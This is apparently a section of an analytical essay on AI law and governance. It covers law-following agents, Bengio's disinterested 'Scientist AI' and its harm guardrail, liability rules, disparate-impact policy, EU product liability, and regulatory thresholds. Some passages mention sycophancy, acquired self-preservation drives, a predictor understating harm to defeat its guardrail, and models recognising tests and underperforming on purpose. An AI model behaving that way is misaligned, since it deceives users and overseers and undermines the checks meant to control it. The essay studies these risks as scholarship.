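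O'Keefe and colleagues' argument for law-following AI is strongest when the agents work for government. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government staffed by AI agents willing to break the law on command would lose that protection. Lawsuits afterwards would be a weak deterrent, because immunity rules often shield the state and its officials. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require an agent to pass a test of whether it follows the law before a government could use it in sensitive roles. They are unsure how much regulation is justified for private companies, and they worry that it could hinder innovation and restrict personal freedom. They would not require agents to obey every minor law.

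This argument assumes that an agent can work out what the law requires, that developers can make it comply, and that a test can confirm that it does. The second assumption is the most doubtful. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves say that current methods offer no strong guarantee of compliance, even when a developer sincerely tries to build a law-abiding agent.

Agents would also have trouble following unclear law. An agent that trusted its own reading might act on eccentric legal theories. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but it mustn't base that prediction on bribing the judge or hiding evidence, and some rules that bind governments hardly ever reach a court. Laws about effects are difficult for a different reason, because the agent may lack the data it needs to comply. An agent told to exclude women could recognise that the instruction breaks the Texas ban on intentional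 discrimination. To comply with the Illinois clause, which covers results, it might need interview figures for all 1,000 applicants, which the employer may never have provided. It should therefore be easier to train agents to follow rules about purpose and conduct than rules about outcomes.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Bengio and colleagues think standard training is part of the problem. Pre-training on human writing may teach a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them. A model trained this way could acquire aims that nobody specified. Bengio and colleagues treat sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a current example of misalignment.

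The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. The Predictor is meant to be "disinterested", meaning that it has no preference about the effects of its answers.

The developer would first convert the training data to separate facts from things people have said. If a company's website says that it hires fairly, the dataset would record that the website made this claim on a certain date, not that the claim is true. The Predictor would then treat the claim as evidence to explain, and someone could ask it how likely the claim is to be true. It would likewise treat a fictional character's wish for power as evidence about that character, not as a goal to adopt.

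The training target comes from Bayesian probability, which describes how to update beliefs on evidence. Let P₀ be the prior, the probabilities assumed before seeing the data, and let Dₙ be the dataset of n items. For a statement y in a context x, the target is the posterior, the probability after taking the data into account:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The Predictor's own estimate, Q(y | x), should come as close to this as possible.

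The crucial requirement is "consequence-invariant" training, in which nothing that an answer causes in the world can affect the training. Suppose someone asks how likely a bank is to fail next month. A public answer of 90% could start a run that makes the bank fail. If the developer rewarded the Predictor whenever its published forecasts came true, training would favour forecasts that cause the events they predict. Bengio and colleagues propose that the developer fix the data in advance and never use the results of deployment to adjust the Predictor or select its successors. The Predictor could still forecast a bank run, but training would never have rewarded it for starting one. This would break sharply with commercial practice, in which companies use customer feedback to improve the next version.

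A guardrail then checks each answer before release. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer, and compares the two in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If the probability is 5% with the answer and 1% without it, the difference is about 1.65, so a system with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer.

One concern is that the Predictor might understate the harm and so defeat its own guardrail. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that remains dangerous despite the guardrail. To cause serious harm, it would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and training never rewards that pattern. As a rough example, if a disaster needed 20 independent underestimates, each with a one-in-ten chance, its probability would be one in 10²⁰. The proof can't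 multiply probabilities this way because errors in a neural network can share a cause. It relies on assumptions about how rare dangerous Predictors are before training and how training changes the odds.

The main objection is that a proof about a design applies to a working system only if that system meets the proof's assumptions. Bengio and colleagues state what converting the data must achieve, but they don't supply a finished method for doing it. The proof would no longer apply if the conversion left some human claims stated as facts, or if some part of training indirectly rewarded results.

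The guarantee is also narrower than safety in general. It covers hidden aims in the Predictor but not mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger by what the evidence supports, so both the Predictor and the guardrail could miss a hazard that the data gives no hint of. People can also misuse an honest Predictor, or build it into an agent that pursues goals they choose.

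## Liability for harm regardless of intent

Even a well-trained model will sometimes hurt somebody, and courts then have to decide who pays. Liability often depends on what the responsible person intended or knew, which is awkward to apply when an AI caused the harm and nobody told it to. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose judging the people behind the AI by what they did about its risks rather than by anyone's state of mind.

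### Agents without intentions

American libel law shows the difficulty of basing liability for AI on intent. A public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to list a politician's crimes and it invents some. Ayres and Balkin argue that asking about the chatbot's malice makes no sense, because it doesn't have intentions in the way people do. Its developer may never have heard of the politician. If liability requires a guilty mind, a company could escape it by replacing employees with software.

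Courts already judge people whose thoughts they cannot observe, and corporations, which have no single mind. Sometimes they ascribe intent, as when they treat a person who knew that an act was substantially certain to injure somebody as having intended the injury. In other cases they apply an objective standard and ask what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program took reasonable care.

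The argument depends on why the law considers states of mind. Ayres and Balkin think the best reason is liberty, since people who fear a lawsuit over every mistake may not say things that are true and valuable. The US Supreme Court gave this reason in *Counterman v. Colorado*, when it required prosecutors to prove that a person charged over online threats had some understanding that his statements were threatening. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be scared into silence.

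The threat of liability can make developers too cautious. A company that was liable for every crime its chatbot falsely attributed to someone might make the chatbot refuse to discuss politicians, and users would lose accurate answers along with the false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests don't normally earn speech more protection than speakers' interests do. A newspaper that libels someone with actual malice can't defend itself by citing its readers' interests. This reply shows that nobody has a right to the libel, but it doesn't address how much accurate speech might also be lost. The standard they choose addresses that concern better, because a developer that takes reasonable care isn't liable for every hallucination.

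Under one proposal, courts hearing libel cases would treat a chatbot as a possibly defective product rather than a careless journalist. Its developer would have to choose training data carefully, build filters, test the system and keep it up to date. The developer would also have to warn users, though a warning would not excuse a bad design. A user who published the output without checking it could be liable too. The proposal also includes a safe harbour for copyright. A company that took reasonable steps, such as filtering out text that closely copies its training data, could claim fair use even if some copying still occurred.

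Their general principle is that replacing a human agent with an AI should not lower anyone's duty of care. In the hiring example, this would close the gap in the Texas ban. A court would ask whether the developer had tested the ranking and whether the employer had checked its results, and nobody would have to show that the manager wanted to keep women out. But the Texas Legislature deliberately required intent, so it would have to change the law first.

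### Who pays for the accidents that remain

Negligence law makes a company pay for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay for the harm its system causes however careful it was. In their shorter essay of the same name, Ayres and Balkin list both reasonable care and strict liability as objective standards. Their proposals for libel and copyright rely on reasonable care, and they would apply strict liability to AI where the law already applies it to humans.

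Suppose a developer's system has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $4 million safeguard would cut that chance to 1%. The safeguard would reduce the expected harm (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss) from $20 million to $10 million. That $10 million reduction is more than the safeguard costs, so buying it is clearly worthwhile for society.

In a negligence case, a court can compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented, much as it would when judging a product's design. A developer would be careless to skip a precaution that cost less than that harm. Here we assume that a careless developer must pay for the whole loss.

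| | Skips the safeguard | Buys the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected harm | $20 million | $10 million |
| Developer's expected cost under negligence | $20 million | $4 million |
| Developer's expected cost under strict liability | $20 million | $14 million |
| Expected harm left with victims under negligence | None | $10 million |
| Expected harm left with victims under strict liability | None | None |

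The developer buys the safeguard under either rule, but the rules differ in who bears the remaining $10 million. Under negligence the victims bear it, because the developer took all the care a court could require. Ayres and Balkin want AI companies to "internalize the costs of the risks they impose", but a reasonable-care standard leaves half of the original risk with other people.

The liability rule also affects whether the developer releases the system. Suppose the developer expects to earn $12 million before paying for safeguards or damages. It would make $8 million under negligence and release the system, but under strict liability it would expect to lose $2 million and not release it. If the system's total benefit to everyone is $12 million, strict liability gives the better result. But if customers gain far more from the system than they pay for it, strict liability could block a product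 that does more good than harm.

Strict liability also rewards safeguards that a judge wouldn't know to ask for. If the developer's engineers discover that $3 million of further testing would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.5%, the tests would save $5 million in expected damages under strict liability. Under negligence, they would save nothing unless a court was likely to learn of them and decide that a reasonable developer would have run them. This advantage is substantial because AI developers know much more about their systems than courts do.

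Lawmakers can combine strict liability with negligence. Ayres and Balkin cite a US Senate bill from December 2023 on AI in finance, which would have imposed strict liability for certain violations of securities law unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. In practice this is close to negligence, except that the defendant has to prove it took reasonable care.

### A developer that cannot pay

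If the developer has only $200 million to pay the $1 billion in damages, it cannot lose more than $200 million. Under strict liability, its expected payment is 2% of $200 million, or $4 million, without the safeguard, and 1%, or $2 million, with it. The safeguard now saves the developer only $2 million but still costs $4 million, so the developer skips it. If the disaster happens, the victims share $200 million and absorb the other $800 million in losses.

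Under strict liability, a developer would need at least $400 million in assets for this safeguard to be worth buying. Negligence works slightly better because buying the safeguard removes all liability. This saves a developer with $200 million the full $4 million, so it just breaks even. A developer with less would skip the safeguard under both rules, and raising the damages wouldn't help because it couldn't pay them.

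The usual reply is that a legislature could require the developer to carry $1 billion of insurance in order to operate. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, a fair premium would be $20 million without the safeguard and $10 million with it. Spending $4 million on the safeguard would then save the developer $10 million in premiums, and victims would be paid in full. The insurance would have to be compulsory, because a company that can lose only $200 million has little reason to insure against the remaining $800 million, which other people would lose.

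This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place and how much it helps. If the insurer charges every developer the same, buying the safeguard doesn't lower a developer's premium. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but rare accidents leave few claims, and the next model may fail in different ways. Insurers also rely on customers not all having accidents at once. Fires in different cities are mostly unrelated, while a flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of businesses on the same day. An insurer might respond by capping its cover at, say, $300 million, and the developer would again have too little reason to prevent losses above the cap.

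In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance or pooled compensation funds for cases where AI systems are opaque, adaptive and widely used. A fund can pay victims after a developer goes bankrupt. But if every developer pays the same levy, the fund, like a flat premium, doesn't reward developers for reducing risk.

### Unequal effects in hiring

Whether US employment law should judge discrimination by intent or by effect has become a political dispute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both. In disparate treatment, an employer intentionally treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Disparate impact, the unequal effect of a practice that looks neutral, can be unlawful even without intent. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump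 Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

Employers often check for it with the four-fifths rule, which compares the rates at which a practice selects people from each group. Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another:

40% ÷ 60% ≈ 0.67

The rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, so this tool fails. It would have passed if it had selected 48 people from the second group. The rule is crude because it ignores the number of applicants. A tool that selected 6 of 10 people from one group and 4 of 10 from the other would have the same ratio. But if everyone had a 50% chance of being selected, a gap at least that wide would appear about half the time by luck. With 100 people in each group, a gap that wide would appear less than 1% of the time.

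An employer that fails the test is not automatically liable. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) sets out the steps under Title VII. The applicants must identify a particular practice that causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicants can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, such as the same tool without a penalty for career breaks. Disparate impact is therefore not strict liability, because an employer can justify an unequal result.

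President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), makes it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directs federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. Trump's main argument is that employers who fear these lawsuits will balance their workforce by race or sex, which would itself be discrimination. The order describes the presumption against an employer as nearly insurmountable, which is hard to reconcile with the business necessity defence. The concern about balancing is more serious, because the employer in the example could pass the four-fifths test by selecting eight more people from the second group, whatever their qualifications. *Trump's Executive Order*, by the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference, accuses the president of fundamentally misunderstanding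 the law and objects that agencies are under pressure to abandon pending cases and court orders already won.

The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, issuing an opinion that liability based on unequal effects alone is unconstitutional. Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* reports that the department would accept disparate impact only as a means of uncovering intentional discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has also moved to rescind the interpretive parts of its 1978 guidelines on hiring tests. It sent the rule for White House review on 16 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, and planned for it to take effect in January 2027.

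Title VII remains in force. Only Congress can change it, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026), which covers another withdrawal in October, confirms that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. State laws such as the Illinois clause also still apply, although the executive order directs the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides them. In practice, however, applicants have lost a great deal of help, because someone who was not offered an interview rarely knows how a tool ranked everyone else, and a federal investigator is much better placed to find out.

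Rescinding the guidelines also removes an accepted way for employers to defend a hiring test but leaves their liability intact, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Employers can't safely stop tracking disparities either, because an unexplained disparity can be circumstantial evidence of intentional discrimination. An employer whose tool produced a ratio of 0.67 every month, and who couldn't explain it, might therefore face a claim even under a rule based only on intent.

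### Europe's rules for defective products

The European Union has moved towards liability without fault, at least for certain injuries. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly counts software as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless, and the manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract.

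The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier products. The original text covered products marketed "after 9 December", which would have left out anything launched on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this to "after 8 December".

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, so a narrow statement of purpose protects a manufacturer less than it can under the AI Act. They must also consider the effect of a system's ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers normally escape liability for defects that arise after a product goes on sale, but not if the cause is a software update under their control or the lack of an update needed for safety.

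Suppose an app that calculates insulin doses tells a patient to take far too much. The patient must prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She probably can't see how the model works. But if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test records. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the app was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it, provided she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

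Calling this strict liability is slightly misleading, because a system can hurt someone without being defective. In the $1 billion example, the manufacturer would bear the remaining $10 million only if courts traced those accidents to a defect. Even then, it would have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That could matter a lot for AI, whose developers regularly find new ways for models to fail. EU countries may keep existing rules that remove this defence, or introduce new ones for specific categories of product where the public interest justifies it.

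The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim for their injuries. The directive doesn't cover a missed job interview, so the women in the hiring example have no claim unless the rejection made them ill.

In September 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which might have helped people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence and, under specific conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to withdraw the proposal. Its stated reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement"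 among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It approved the withdrawal on 16 July, according to the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), published in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025. Each country's own law therefore still mostly governs fault-based claims over AI.

### When victims cannot prove the cause

The EU's presumptions respond to a general weakness of liability. Herbosch explains in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that a machine-learning system learns its own way of turning inputs into outputs, through millions or billions of computations that don't follow human reasoning. Even its developers often can't predict or explain a particular result. A victim may know that a system hurt her but be unable to say which design decision was responsible.

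If victims often fail to prove their case, developers have less reason to be careful. Under strict liability, the $4 million safeguard was worth buying because it saved $10 million in expected damages. If only 30% of valid claims succeed, the safeguard saves $3 million, so the developer skips it. It pays for itself only if at least 40% of valid claims succeed.

Under a negligence rule, a careless developer might even pay nothing, contrary to the earlier assumption that it pays for the whole loss. The safeguard would have halved the risk, so half of the disasters that occur without it would have happened anyway. If the law requires victims to show that the missing safeguard more likely than not caused their loss, they can't, because the odds are exactly even. Strict liability avoids this problem because the victim only has to connect the harm to the system, or under the EU's rules to a defect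 in it, and doesn't have to prove that a more careful developer would have prevented it.

Compensation also has limits that better evidence can't fix. A payment after a fatal overdose goes to the patient's family, and a woman who wins damages over a missed interview doesn't get back the years she might have spent in the job. These limits are a stronger objection to liability as a remedy than as a deterrent, since a developer that expects to pay for deaths still has a reason to prevent them. But deterrence fails when the developer can't pay, and damages from the worst disasters are the most likely to exceed its assets. A later section discusses whether regulators can wait for such harm.

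### Treating an AI's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay agree that AI systems aren't legal persons, but they think the law can still treat an AI's conduct as intentional. Legal intent has never depended only on what someone was thinking. In the American case of *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who said he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm still had to sell it, because his words and actions had reasonably seemed serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent.

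They therefore separate an AI's legal status from the attribution of its conduct. Attribution means that a court treats what the AI did as intentional for a particular legal purpose and holds a person or company responsible for it, without giving the AI rights or duties. Attribution can vary between areas of law, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial.

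Gervais and Nay propose five factors for courts to weigh:

- how far the system chooses its own actions without human control;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design leads people to trust or depend on it;
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour;
- whether it operates in a sensitive setting, such as healthcare or services for children.

In a test of the second factor, AI agents faced a series of obstacles in each of 50 trials. They never drifted from their assigned goal, and some switched programming languages or wrote their own cryptographic code to get around the obstacles. This is reasonable evidence that agents can pursue a goal flexibly, but it doesn't show who should be responsible, because somebody had given them the goal.

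The last three factors have less to do with intent. Opacity doesn't make a system's actions more purposeful, though it may be a good reason to make the developer produce evidence. A design that encourages children to depend on a chatbot is better evidence of the developer's choices than of the chatbot's aims. Gervais and Nay discuss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought after a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot took his own life. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let the case go ahead based on the product's design and the foreseeable risk to users. The court didn't need to find that the chatbot intended anything, so an objective standard could have supported the same decision.

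Gervais and Nay count Ayres and Balkin among scholars who deny that AI can have intentions and trace responsibility to humans. The two positions are closer than this suggests, because Ayres and Balkin would also let courts presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions. The main difference is that Ayres and Balkin would presume intent whenever a law requires it, while Gervais and Nay would base the attribution on how the particular system behaves and where it operates.

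The choice matters most under laws that punish only intentional conduct. Suppose the employer removes names from the CVs, and the hiring agent starts marking the same applicants down for belonging to women's sports teams, then finds another substitute when the employer removes that information too. On Gervais and Nay's approach, the agent's persistence would support treating the discrimination as intentional, and a court could attribute it to the employer or developer even if neither wanted it. That would still be a bold reading of the Texas ban, which depends on a person's own intent.

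## Duties set by capability, reach or measured effects

Courts usually judge a company's care after something has gone wrong. A legislature that wants certain companies to take precautions earlier has to say which ones. It often does this by setting a threshold on something it can measure and giving extra duties to every company that reaches it. US banks with at least $250 billion in assets, for example, face closer scrutiny than smaller ones.

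*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts thresholds for AI into four kinds, based on the developer, the cost of building a model, the model's capabilities, or its impact on the public. It advises legislators to start from the purpose of the rule. A state that wants to protect start-ups could exempt companies with few staff, while one that fears large-scale disruption could set a threshold based on the number of users. The report also advises legislators to consider when the quantity they choose becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. New York City's law on automated hiring tools left employers to decide whether it covered them, so when an employer published no audit, outsiders could not tell whether it was breaking the law or outside its scope.

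### Training compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. A common estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are mainly the model's weights, and the tokens are the pieces of text it processes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

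The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, broadly a risk of serious harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission and then assess and reduce the risks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The model in the example is just below this threshold, and one with twice as many parameters would exceed it.

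The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act such as the model's size, test results and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reaching that number doesn't trigger the duties by itself, because the Commission still has to decide that the model poses systemic risk.

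California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. So does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 also counts the compute a developer spends on later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by shifting compute out of the original training run.

Compute is an input to training and only loosely tracks what a model can do. Its main advantage is timing, because a developer has to budget for it before training starts. Bommasani and colleagues add that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute and that data-centre operators could verify it. But they also note that image, text and audio models need very different amounts, that any fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve, and that compute doesn't measure how many people will use a model or what they will use it for. They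 conclude that legislators should not use it alone.

A developer can avoid the threshold by stopping training just below it, or by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. It could also misreport how much compute it used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures that developers reported themselves and had no independent technical means of checking them.

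The opposite problem is that a fixed threshold gradually covers more models. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models soon covers many ordinary ones. The Commission can change the EU's threshold, but the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

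### Company size and number of users

SB 53 places some duties on every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same revenue threshold.

Revenue is a better measure of a company's ability to pay for compliance than of the danger its AI poses. It is known after each financial year, and an auditor can check it. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large firm can't stay below the revenue threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would still fall below it.

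Bommasani and colleagues generally advise against thresholds based on company size. Small firms can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and even OpenAI and Anthropic can look small by headcount. A size test could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 excludes those companies because it applies only if a company has also trained a very large model, but it can still miss small firms that build influential models.

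The number of users tracks exposure. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives extra duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first chatbot to receive this status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

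OpenAI had four months to comply. It must assess and reduce risks to minors, users' mental wellbeing, elections and several other interests. It must also undergo an outside audit every year and give vetted researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. It can withdraw the designation if a service stays below 45 million users for a year.

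A user count depends on which users the law includes. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's users. They had argued in 2023 that web access would make ChatGPT a search engine under the DSA, because people could use it to search "in principle, all websites". A chatbot with as many users but no web search would not fit that definition. The designation also leaves open how the Commission will treat conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web.

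A company could also spread its users across other firms' products. If it supplied a model to ten search applications with 30 million EU users each, none would reach 45 million, though together they might serve 300 million accounts.

### Measuring capabilities and effects directly

Legislators use compute and revenue partly because these are easier to measure than the risks that concern them. They could instead set a threshold by what a model can do, such as how many security flaws it finds in a standard set of programs. Bommasani and colleagues consider this approach promising for addressing misuse, since the test is closely related to the harm and outsiders can repeat it. But it requires agreement on which tests to trust, and nobody can run them until the model exists. A developer might avoid the threshold by testing carelessly, or a model might recognise the test and perform below its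 ability.

Observed effects come closest to what the public cares about. The Illinois clause on discrimination in employment is based on effects, although it sets no numerical threshold. But effects become known only after people have used a system. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can hardly be expected to have documented its training data to a special standard if it learns only after release that the standard applied. It may never learn this if it has published the weights and other companies run the model. An employer can also hide its results by not recording the sex of the people it interviews.

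South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates "high-impact AI", meaning systems that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including energy, healthcare, hiring and loan screening. Whether a system qualifies depends on its expected impact, judged largely by its field of use, rather than on measured effects.

### Three systems under the same laws

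Suppose three companies operate everywhere these laws apply:

- An AI company with annual revenue of $3 billion trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Only its own engineers use the model, to write code and run experiments.
- A firm with 20 staff sells employers a CV-screening model that took 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. The employers use it on five million applicants.
- A company with annual revenue of $300 million runs a chatbot on the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model described above. It has 200 million users worldwide, including 60 million in the EU who use its web search each month, and 12,000 registered business users in the EU.

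| Rule | Internal model | CV screener | Popular chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Probably covered | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII criteria | Already above the compute line | No, not a general-purpose model | Possibly, if the Commission designates it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk purpose (from December 2027) | No | Yes | Only if its purpose includes a listed use |
| DSA, 45 million EU users | No | No | Yes, as a search engine |
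| SB 53 framework duty, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | No | Yes | Only in listed fields |
| Illinois, discriminatory effect in employment | No | Its customers, if the effect occurs | Employers who use it for hiring, if the effect occurs |

No rule in the table clearly covers all three systems. The internal model has no public users, so the DSA would not cover it even if it were the most dangerous of the three. SB 53 covers it directly, because a large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU AI Act's coverage is less clear. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis which finds that the Act applies to internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the duties would operate there.

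The CV screener's training compute is about 1/17,000 of the EU's threshold, and laws that set duties by scale don't cover it. Yet if it wrongly rejected only 1% of applicants, 50,000 people would lose a chance at a job. The EU and South Korean laws that do cover it apply because of its purpose. They mostly don't depend on its scale, and would apply even if it had screened only 500 people.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) finds that this pattern is common, with rules tending to target acute risks visible in a model or system and to neglect harms that build up across society. The paper distinguishes between bias in a model's output, what an organisation does with that output, and the combined effect on a population. A recruiter at one company might correct a bad ranking. But if hundreds of employers buy the same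 screening tool, a woman it marks down for a career break could lose out at many of them, and no single employer's figures would show this.

The chatbot has 200 million users, but it falls outside California's SB 53 and the compute presumption in the EU's AI Act. The EU can still regulate it under the Digital Services Act, and the Commission can use Annex XIII of the AI Act to add duties for the model itself. SB 53 has no equivalent provision based on reach.

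### Capability added after training

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari argues that training compute is becoming a worse guide because developers increasingly add capability when people use a model. They can let the model reason for longer, try a problem many times, or work as an agent with tools and a memory.

Suppose a model finds a flaw in a program on 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and a tool can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is:

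1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Giving a model more compute at the time of use does not change its training compute. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might need only 10²⁴ in a model given this extra compute. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but they show how a developer could stay below every current threshold.

A model below a training-compute threshold isn't necessarily weak, but training compute is still useful. Extra attempts help most where someone can easily check the answer, and developers can apply the same techniques to their largest models. If every developer uses these techniques, a bigger training run may still produce the more capable system.

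Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, criticize US security policy more broadly. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, was concerned with effects such as help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, but it based developers' reporting duties on an input, compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Gupta and Reddie argue that such a threshold can miss harmful systems and include models with no connection to weapons.

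Their best evidence is from military AI. Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on modest hardware. Another example is a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to identify radar and missile parts on US and allied destroyers. Both kinds of model need far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

These examples show that compute is a poor measure of military danger in general. They are weaker evidence against a rule aimed at the most capable general-purpose models, which were the order's main concern. Such a rule is meant to identify models that can explain how to make a pathogen. A small targeting model can't do that, so the rule hasn't failed if it misses one.

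Gupta and Reddie propose to define AI weaponisation as either the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm or gain an advantage in conflict, or a system's "objective immediate capability" to do so, whatever its developer intended. They call this definition effects-based, though it combines a test of intent with a test of capability. Regulators would apply the definition with regularly updated benchmarks that also take account of a system's data and algorithms.

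Gupta and Reddie also blame the focus on inputs for unstable policy, which they think is easy to reverse when nobody has defined the harm that the controls should prevent. The US Commerce Department issued a framework for controlling exports of chips and models in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would rescind it. In December 2025 the government allowed sales of advanced Nvidia chips to approved customers in China. If the harm were clearly defined, officials would have to explain what risk they were accepting, but a new administration could still choose to accept more.

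### Why regulators still count compute

Large training runs are hard to hide and can be measured while there is still time to act. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari lists three properties that make compute suitable for regulation. It is detectable, because large runs need data centres and a great deal of power; excludable, because governments can restrict access to advanced chips; and quantifiable. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy or conceal.

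Some of the checking could start soon, since cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from this kind of data with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody had systematically tested the software on customers trying to disguise their work, and one cloud company can't see what a customer runs elsewhere.

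Early notice helps most with the internal model. A rule based on user numbers would never cover it, and a capability test can't be run until the weights exist and could be stolen. A compute rule lets a regulator ask about security and testing before the training run begins. Ansari favours using compute as a first screen and then examining the models it identifies more closely, as do Bommasani and colleagues. This seems right for the internal model, but a compute screen can't identify the CV screener, so hiring tools need a separate rule.

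Bommasani and colleagues also want legislators to be able to replace the measure as well as the number. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the department can't make them itself.

### Outcome targets and private regulators

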